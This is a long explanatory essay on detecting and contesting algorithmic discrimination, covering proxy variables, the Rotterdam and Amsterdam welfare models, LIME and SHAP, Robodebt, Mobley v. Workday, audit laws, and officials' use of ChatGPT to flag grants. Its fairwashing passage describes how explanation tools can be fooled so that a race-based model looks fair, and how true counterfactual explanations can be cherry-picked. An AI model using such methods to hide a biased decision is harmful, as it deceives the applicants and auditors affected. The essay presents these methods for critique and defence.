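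| Home and school | Black applicants | White applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, East High | 320 | 20 | 50.6 |
| South, West High | 80 | 80 | 55.0 |
| North, East High | 80 | 80 | 55.0 |
| North, West High | 20 | 320 | 59.4 |

Someone could guess an applicant's race correctly 80 percent of the time from postcode alone. For applicants from the south who went to East High, the guess would be right 94 percent of the time. If the company interviews everyone who scores above 52, it rejects 64 percent of the Black applicants and 4 percent of the white ones. A paired test on race finds nothing because the file has no race field to change. Counting rejections by race reveals the gap if someone has recorded the applicants' race. Changing the postcode on a rejected file then shows how the gap arises.

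Someone who re-runs a model to test for racial bias must decide whether to change the postcode along with the race. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a similar choice in Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman's 1995 study of car dealers. They sent 38 testers to about 150 dealerships with the same script, similar clothes and similar rented cars. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. The researchers did not try to remove differences in accent, and the textbook defends this because accent is part of what people understand by race. Holding every such difference constant would make the test understate discrimination, as matched résumés do. The textbook also warns against treating a passed test as proof of fairness.

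### Untested cases and unseen outcomes

Even someone with the whole model cannot test every combination of inputs. If each of the 315 facts in Rotterdam's model had only two possible values, there would be about 10⁹⁵ combinations. The journalists instead built profiles from traits that had each raised scores when tested alone and from interviews with people the city had investigated. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as it was to flag a single Dutch man. Some of the invented people were implausible, such as a parent over 60 with a small child, and the model might never be used to score anyone like them. Rotterdam also retrained the model every year, so the results are exact only for the 2020–2021 version.

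The training data also underrepresented young people. It contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than anything else, and the model scored young people as riskier.

The journalists could not find out whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others, because the city withheld the results showing who had broken the rules. Even with those results, they would have run into the selective labels problem, since a decision-maker sees outcomes only for the people it selects. Suppose the real-estate company hired 70 of 1,000 women and 60 of those 70 sold well. Its records don't show whether the other 930 would have sold well, so nobody can calculate how many good saleswomen the screener turned away.

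Selection can also distort what a model learns. About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 percent of recipients the city had chosen at random. The rest of the data came from sources such as anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups. If tips uncovered more fraud than other methods and more often concerned women, the model would associate women with fraud even if men and women cheated equally often. Random selection avoids this problem, but an employer using it would have to hire some applicants its screener had rejected.

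Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50 percent better at finding fraud than choosing people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". The city's code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups disproportionately, but the city confirmed it had not used the script. The city told the journalists it had changed the inputs four times and suspended the model in 2021 after other internal assessments found bias it could not remove.

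### Explanations made afterwards

None of these tests gives a person a reason for a particular decision. Companies often try to provide one with software that explains a prediction after the model has made it. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, alter the details in a person's file and measure how the model's score changes.

For the woman the real-estate company rejected, LIME would make many altered copies of her file, run them through the screener and fit a simple weighted formula to the scores. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule, which is to choose the simple formula *g* that minimises

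Σ [*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*)]² π(*x′*) + Ω(*g*).

Here *f* is the screener and each *x′* is an altered copy. The weight π(*x′*) is larger for copies that resemble her real file, and Ω(*g*) penalizes using many terms. LIME presents the weights in *g* as the explanation, although they only approximate what the screener does with files like hers.

SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose the average applicant scores 50, she scores 40, and only her postcode and experience matter. The average score is 46 with her postcode and other applicants' experience, and 47 with her experience and other applicants' postcodes. Her postcode therefore lowers her score by 4 points if SHAP adds it first and 7 if it adds it second, an average of 5.5. Her experience lowers it by 3 or 6, an average of 4.5. Together these averages account for the 10-point gap. Averaging over orders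 is as much a convention here as it was in the earlier example, where it split the hiring gap between outcome and input. With many facts the number of orders becomes enormous, so the software usually estimates the average.

The two methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used such tools, 21 of whom said that explanations of the same prediction often conflicted. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate study, when data scientists were shown conflicting explanations, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide in 86 percent of their responses.

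Recent work explains some of this disagreement but doesn't resolve it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of the methods calculate different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten factors, but home ownership, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh under SHAP. A lender could therefore give different answers about what its model mainly relies on, each supported by a respectable method.

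Explanations can also change when decisions don't. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped the values of one numerical input into bands. This changed at most 5.8 percent of predictions, but in as many as 94 percent of cases the SHAP values changed substantially while the decision stayed the same. The order of importance barely changed, which suggests that people can trust the ranking more than the sizes of the SHAP values, though the experiment covered only one dataset and one family of models. Running LIME a second time changed its ranking more than the grouping did. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), models of different types can make the same predictions and still receive different SHAP explanations, so a company's choice among equally accurate screeners can also change the reasons it gives for its decisions.

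A company with something to hide could exploit this. Slack and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP can give innocent-looking explanations for a model that decides on race alone. *Fairwashing* (2019) named the wider danger that someone will explain an unfair model in a way that makes it look fairer. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such an explanation can also fit later decisions it was not designed to cover, and even other models, which makes the deception hard to detect.

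A company can mislead an applicant with a true explanation. Suppose the woman would have got an interview if she had had either one more year of experience or a different postcode. The company can tell her only about the experience. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes how a provider can choose among such explanations to hide a sensitive fact. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) attributes the problem to the lack of a single correct explanation that a court could use to check the company's choice.

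Researchers have developed some defences. *SHLIME* (2025) reports that certain combinations of LIME and SHAP detect hidden bias better, and an evaluation method in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones every time in a repeat of the Slack experiment. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible if auditors rely on explanations made afterwards and do not inspect the model directly, even when everyone can see the model's predictions. Bias is harder to hide from a count of outcomes, because the model that decides on race alone still rejects real applicants by race, whatever reason LIME and SHAP give.

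### Readable models or tested ones

Rudin thinks organisations should use models that people can read for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched a model in every case could replace it, so any explanation worth having alongside the model must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matches the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell that person their explanation is wrong.

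Even a formula that closely matches a model's predictions can mislead people about how the model works. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Someone could imitate such a model quite accurately with a formula that includes race, and wrongly conclude that the original uses race too. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial bias.

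Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules performed about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Having fewer entries also reduces clerical error. If each entry independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Anyone who reads the three rules can also see that one of them uses sex and can object to it.

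Rudin proposes forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A milder rule would make organisations report how well a readable model performs on the same task. Rudin concedes that readable models can take more work and expertise to build, and that a company would struggle to charge for a three-rule model it had to publish.

The Rotterdam case supports the view of Kleinberg and colleagues that outsiders can trace a disparity between groups without reading the model, since the journalists measured the penalty for poor Dutch without following any of the model's 500 trees. It also supports Rudin's view on reasons for individual decisions, because a recipient whom the city investigated could not have got a dependable reason from the model. The model performed so poorly that the city would have risked little accuracy by replacing it with a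 short list of rules.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues called transparency a naive solution and thought auditing had technical and legal limits. They preferred technical tools, including cryptographic ones that let an organisation prove it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule. The law professor Pauline Kim answered that such tools cannot guarantee fair results, because bias often comes from social conditions outside the code. A correct proof that Rotterdam had run the same decision trees on every recipient would not have shown that the trees penalised recipients for their poor Dutch.

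They also disagreed about *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the firefighters' case. Kroll and colleagues suggested that it might stop an employer from correcting a bias found in an audit. Kim reads the ruling more narrowly, because New Haven threw out the exam results of identifiable people who had already taken the test, whereas an employer that revises its algorithm for future applicants takes nothing from any particular person.

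### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each fact about an applicant, so a person can see on a graph how each fact affects the score. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and used only 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which could stand in for ethnicity. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how a council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to use fewer facts, but later called for an end to the project because it considered the project disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were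 fraudulent.

The city supplied the code and documents as soon as journalists asked for them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. This required trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures, but Lighthouse Reports thinks the arrangement could become a template for auditing public algorithms.

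The journalists could see that the answer depended on how they measured fairness. These are their figures for the city's original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with sound applications | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

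The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in this data and 47 percent of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. Because these rates differ, no model that wrongly flags some applications can treat the two groups equally on all four measures. If a model flagged the same share of each group, and the same share of those flags were wrong, it would wrongly flag the same share of each group. But a smaller share of the non-Dutch applications were sound, so non-Dutch applicants with sound applications would face a higher risk of a wrong flag.

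The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the original model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

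The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave those from non-Western applicants less weight and those from Western applicants more, and they did the reverse among sound applications. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. In a live pilot of nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also increased the number of investigations and was no better than the caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

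Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to a threshold set too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. The journalists found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. People could read how the model used each of its 15 facts, but only the pilot showed whom it would treat unfairly. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology argues more generally that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

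The outside tests also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without, a difference the city had not looked for. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that correcting for nationality might still leave migrant women, or those in certain neighbourhoods, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 and a further €35,000 on consultants. It went back to its caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had measured but never systematically corrected. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

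## Why errors that could be found often are not

Rotterdam's code included a bias check that the city never ran. Even when a test finds an error, the error remains until someone with authority fixes it. Benefits agencies in Colorado and Australia got rules wrong for years, although those rules were far simpler than Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. Job applicants in the United States who want to test a hiring system can't get the data. Laws that require audits or explanations could help, but so far they demand little and regulators have enforced them weakly.

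### Plain errors left in place

In September 2004 Colorado launched a computer system to decide who should receive food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Danielle Citron, a law professor, reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the programmers who translated the law into code had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law. Another cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems, which Colorado law did not allow. The system made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions.

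These errors should have been easy to find, because a coded rule is written down and applies to everyone, so a lawyer could have compared each one with the statute. Citron argues that the programmers were in effect making new policy. Agencies normally must publish rule changes for comment, but nobody published these. The patients learned only that the state had turned them down, since such systems often kept no record of which rules had decided a case. Citron proposed that agencies test their software and keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every decision.

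Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a formula that anyone could check by hand. From 2015 the government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their income in tax records. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total, *Y*, for the year. The scheme divided that total by the 26 fortnights in a year and treated the average, *ȳ* = *Y*/26, as the person's income in every one of them. If *b*(*y*) is the benefit due to someone who earns *y* in a fortnight, and *yᵢ* is what the person reported for fortnight *i*, the supposed debt was

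*D* = Σᵢ [*b*(*yᵢ*) − *b*(*ȳ*)],

added up over the fortnights in which the person received benefits.

Suppose, using simplified rates, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income, and receives $500 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. The scheme spreads her $26,000 income evenly over the year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would have been due 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50. The scheme therefore calculates that she was overpaid by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her $5,850, although she owes nothing.

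The averaging formula works for people who earn the same amount all year, but people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year usually don't. Officials used to ask employers for pay records when the figures didn't match. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

People inside the government knew of the problem before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging did not fit the legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt, and the government did not appeal. The ruling helped the person who had brought the case, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and they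 did not bind the department in other cases. Officials kept using the formula until November 2019, when the government abandoned it shortly before the Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid. When it approved a settlement in 2021, the court put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 of them.

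Anyone could learn Robodebt's formula and recalculate a debt. Recipients could get their own debts cancelled, but they could not make the government change the formula, so more transparency would have done little for them.

Public anger can push officials to act, and people may feel less of it when a computer discriminates. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues describe six studies in which participants read about sexist, racist or ageist hiring by either a person or an algorithm. The participants included employees of Norwegian technology firms and a sample chosen to resemble the British population. People were less outraged by the algorithm, mainly because they were less likely to think it was motivated by prejudice. They were also more likely to endorse racial stereotypes after reading about an algorithm that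 discriminated, perhaps because a decision without an obvious motive looks like a judgment of fact.

Bigman and colleagues also analysed an American survey from 2017, in which 2,090 people read about a program that would score job applicants without human involvement. About three-quarters would not want to apply for a job that used it, but fewer than 2 percent of them mentioned bias as a reason. Among the 498 who would apply, 43 percent said the program would be fairer or less biased.

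This is compatible with Morewedge's finding that people notice bias more readily in an algorithm's ratings than in their own, since people can notice a bias without being angry about it. The outrage studies measured reactions to short stories, so they don't show whether less anger leads to fewer complaints or lawsuits. In Australia, a public outcry over Robodebt around the end of 2016 was not enough to stop the government from averaging incomes for almost three more years.

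### Evidence out of applicants' reach

Kim and Eisler point out that many real applicants, unlike the woman in the imaginary lawsuit, don't know who rejected them or how the decision was made. Kim and Eisler see two barriers to a discrimination claim against an algorithm. Applicants often cannot identify the algorithm, because they don't know that one processed their application or which of several programs in a chain ruled them out. They also lack evidence, because they see only their own results and cannot compare outcomes across groups. Applicants rejected by a manager face similar barriers, but Kim and Eisler think better information would remove the barriers to claims against algorithms, because existing law could handle those cases.

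*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of that view. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and every one rejected him, once in less than an hour. Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to hire.

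One person's rejections, even a hundred of them, are weak evidence of discrimination. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness's testimony. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through the software and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. Some people apply for jobs that are much harder to get, and with so many applicants, some will have long runs of rejections even if the software treats everyone fairly. To show that age or race made a difference, Mobley needs other people's results.

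In July 2024 the court let him sue Workday as an agent of the employers. As Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, the court contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. An employer might use a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, but the spreadsheet's maker would have no part in that decision. According to the complaint, Workday's tools recommend some applicants and reject others. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

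In the "unified policy" ruling of May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim because they had all allegedly competed under the same recommendation system. This avoided the obstacle in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, where the managers had no common way of deciding. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) finds only that Mobley had "substantially alleged" a unified policy. The standard at this stage is close to whether a claim is plausible, and meeting it only means that other applicants receive notice of the lawsuit. After the two sides have exchanged evidence, Workday can ask the court to reconsider and break up the group.

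Even sending the notices was difficult. The group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features, which employers can switch on or off, and applicants cannot tell which employers had them on. The plaintiffs proposed letting people choose from a list of all employers that had used Workday, but Workday objected that this would unfairly harm its customers. According to HR Dive, the judge instead told Workday to give an outside administrator a list of the employers that had enabled the features, and the administrator would check whether each person was eligible.

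The plaintiffs then asked for Workday's bias tests and its customers' records of applicants, the evidence they most needed to measure a disparity. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order the company to hand over either. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she found the tests protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs objected that Workday was already using the tests to its advantage, since it had published an "AI Fact Sheet" saying that it tests for bias. The judge held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege.

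Without this protection, a company that expected to see its results in court might not test at all. But the ruling lets a company tell the public that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret, and Maatman and colleagues advise employers to put lawyers in charge of bias testing for this purpose. If the tests found a disparity, the people it harmed might never hear of it.

A party to a lawsuit has to produce only what it possesses or controls, so the question was whether Workday controlled the applicants' records. *AI Hiring Litigation* (CDF Labor Law, 2026) quotes Workday's standard contract, which says each customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its own content. The contract let Workday release a customer's data under a court order, but the judge found that this did not give Workday a right to obtain the data on demand. The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed other companies,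 some of which told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the two sides to reach an agreement.

Later rulings have not given the plaintiffs access to the records. The district judge sent back the question of whether Workday possessed the data simply because it was on the company's servers. According to Strydom, the court decided in July 2026 that Workday did not possess it, because each customer's data is in a separate, password-protected account that Workday's contracts forbid it to enter freely. The ruling on the bias tests also stood. In June the court did let the plaintiffs add claims under California law, as well as an allegation that the tools screen out disabled people by detecting signs such as medical leave (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

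On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. Workday may not be responsible for the missing ages, since many employers avoid asking for them, but nobody can use these records to count rejections by age.

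Workday also disputes that there is a single policy to examine. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer chooses its own settings. If the court agrees, the flatness that Kim and Eisler attribute to algorithms will apply only to one feature as one employer has set it up, and plaintiffs will have to gather evidence employer by employer. Workday also argues that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is suggestive, but it relies on the accounts of people whom almost every employer had rejected, so it couldn't reveal a moderate effect.

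The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. It has not decided whether the tools discriminate. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the plaintiffs still have no comparison by age, which their expert could make in an afternoon with the right data.

### Audits that few employers publish

A law could avoid these disputes by making companies test their systems and publish the results. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. The real-estate company's screener picked 7 percent of women and 13 percent of men, so the women's ratio would be 7/13, or 0.54. The company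 would have to publish this figure, but it could keep using the screener because the law sets no minimum. The law also doesn't require auditors to compare applicants by age or disability, so an audit could miss the disparity that Mobley alleges.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that publishes no audit has no such tool, believes that its managers' involvement exempts it, or is ignoring the law.

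A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints to enforce the law, and had received two in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Relying on complaints makes little sense here, because applicants who don't know that a tool scored them can't complain about it.

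### Records and explanations in Europe

The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties on "high-risk" systems, including those employers use to sort applicants. Developers must design these systems to record events automatically, and both developers and employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act also requires human oversight, but its quality depends on how attentive the people doing it are. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for hiring systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

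Lawsuits can need records for much longer than six months. Mobley's age claim covers applications since September 2020, and in 2026 the plaintiffs were still asking for records. A European employer that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted them before an applicant found a lawyer, unless another law required it to keep them longer. Event logs may also lack what an expert needs to retrain a model, such as the original training data.

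Europeans already have a right to some explanations of automated decisions under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know how the agency had reached its assessment. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such customers are entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed if the customer's personal data had been different.

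The ruling also limits secrecy by requiring a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This step would have helped Workday's applicants because it allows partial disclosure. But a company can cherry-pick the kind of explanation the court suggested, and a true one could still mislead the customer unless the regulator checks which other changes would have altered the result. The right also covers only decisions made solely by automated means, although the court held in 2023 that a credit score can count as one if a lender relies on it heavily.

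### The federal retreat from disparate impact

American applicants have fewer rights to an explanation, and the federal government now opposes disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that lets them sue without one. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 follows an executive order from the previous year that sought to end such liability "to the maximum degree possible", as Crowell & Moring note in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Private claims survive, and Kim and Eisler add that a later administration could reverse the opinion, but for now it makes federal help less likely. The EEOC can demand records from an employer during an investigation, while a private plaintiff usually has to sue first. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*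 (2025).

The opinion would still let courts use unequal results to "smoke out intentional discrimination", as Religion Clause quotes it in *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). Kim and Eisler think this use of the doctrine suits algorithms especially well, but measuring a disparity does not establish intent. The makers of the hospital algorithm chose to predict medical costs, and nothing suggests they wanted the consequences for Black patients. A plaintiff could trace such a disparity precisely and still lose in a court that accepted the opinion's reasoning.

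### Testers, outcome reports and audit rights

Kim and Eisler propose three reforms that they think would let existing law work. The first is to let testers sue. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a tester who had received false information about a vacant apartment to sue under the Fair Housing Act, even if she never intended to rent it. Kim and Eisler would extend this right to people who send invented applications to algorithms. A federal court has already found that researchers who audit websites with fictitious profiles do not break the main American computer-crime law merely by violating a site's terms of service.

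Testers produce their own evidence, so neither privilege nor a contract about data ownership can stop them. According to the EEOC's complaint against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, an applicant rejected by its software applied again with the same details but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup settled the case for $365,000. The test worked because the software used age directly. A paired test that changed only the applicant's race would have missed the bias in the earlier example, where the screener relied on postcodes and schools.

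Testers also usually see the employer's answer and not the software's score, so managers' decisions add noise. With a contact rate of 24 percent, the formula from the résumé audits implies that testers would need about 3,500 applications in each group to distinguish a gap of two percentage points from chance. They couldn't send that many to one small company, but they could spread them among a vendor's thousands of customers if those customers used similar settings. If the law made vendors return the scores, a few pairs of applications might be enough to show that a fixed model used a trait.

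Extending the right to sue may also be harder than Kim and Eisler suggest when they say it needs no change to substantive law. The Fair Housing Act gives people a right to truthful information about whether a home is available. Title VII has no equivalent provision, and lower courts have disagreed about whether employment testers can sue. The Supreme Court has since made it harder to sue over a violation that caused no concrete harm.

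Kim and Eisler's second proposal is to make employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms report the results by protected group. This would give rejected applicants numbers they cannot collect themselves. The model is the EEO-1 workforce report, which the EEOC has now voted to abolish. That report was useful in Mobley's case, where Judge Beeler ordered Workday to produce its own EEO-1 documents. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so the documents were relevant to what it knew about possible disparities. But a report on algorithms' results would have to cover applicants, whom EEO-1 leaves out, at the point where the algorithm scores them. Employers would also have to collect facts that many avoid recording, such as age, and keep them from the people and programs that choose whom to hire.

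The third proposal would give regulators a right to the aggregate results for each group, without requiring companies to reveal source code or trade secrets. Current rules require less disclosure. Kim and Eisler observe that California requires businesses to assess the risks of some automated processing, but to submit only summaries and executives' attestations to the state's privacy agency. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a system, but not to report outcomes regularly afterwards.

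Regulators could use aggregate results to decide where to look, and companies would have little basis for objecting that the totals revealed how their software works. But the totals would not show the cause of a disparity. To find it, a regulator would need the power to have the model retrained, as the woman's expert did, perhaps under the confidential procedure the EU court described. It would also need staff who could do this work, which New York's experience suggests a city agency may lack.

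Of the three, outcome reporting would help most in a case like Mobley's, because applicants cannot produce the figures themselves and a court has refused to make the vendor produce them. Testers could act even where regulators are unwilling. Kim and Eisler are less convincing when they treat missing information as the dominant obstacle everywhere. Australia's government kept sending out Robodebt bills even though it had the formula, a warning from its own lawyers and a tribunal ruling against it, so a right to inspect the system would have given it no new information. In such cases, people need a court ruling that applies to everyone the formula affects and a regulator that does not answer to the officials who run the scheme.

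## When the decision rule is an instruction in plain language

The real-estate company could drop its points table and give every résumé to a language model with the same instruction: "Rate this applicant from 1 to 10 for a sales job, favouring people who have relevant experience and would fit in with our team." If the company keeps a copy, the rejected woman's lawyers can read the instruction without an expert's help, but they can't work out her score from it. The points table gave three points for each year of experience, whereas the instruction doesn't specify whether six years of running a shop counts as relevant, or what sort of person fits in with a team made up mostly of men.

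A scoring rule depends only on the applicant's file, *x*. With a prompt, the chance that the model gives a particular answer *a* is

*P*_θ(*a* | *q*, *x*),

where *q* is the instruction and θ stands for the model's weights. The company wrote *q*, but another firm produced θ, and nobody at either firm wrote down what "fit in" means. The criterion the company actually applies is the way this probability changes from one file to another, which depends on θ as much as on *q*. It may therefore shift if the vendor updates the model or a manager rewords the instruction, even if nobody meant to change the standard. To repeat a decision, an outsider needs the exact wording, the model version, the settings that control random choice and any other text the model received, such as earlier messages in the same conversation.

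### How officials chose which humanities grants to cancel

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and libraries. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the federal ruling that decided the resulting lawsuits, describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

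Executive orders had told agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), among other things. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, took over. Neither had experience in government or in awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot", "equality" and "gay". His spreadsheet had categories for "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

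Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt called for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation. ACLS (2026), the American Council of Learned Societies, which was one of the plaintiffs, lists among the exhibits a spreadsheet of 1,162 descriptions that Fox submitted in this way. Fox didn't define DEI in the prompt, and he admitted that he was unsure what ChatGPT took it to mean. These are some of the answers:

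| Project | Answer | Explanation, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the Civil War | Yes | The event affected Black civil rights |
| Talks about Chinese American war veterans | Yes | Recognises the veterans' contributions |
| War literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | Focuses on veterans |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concert broadcasts | Yes | Shares cultural heritage |
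| Restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | Celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
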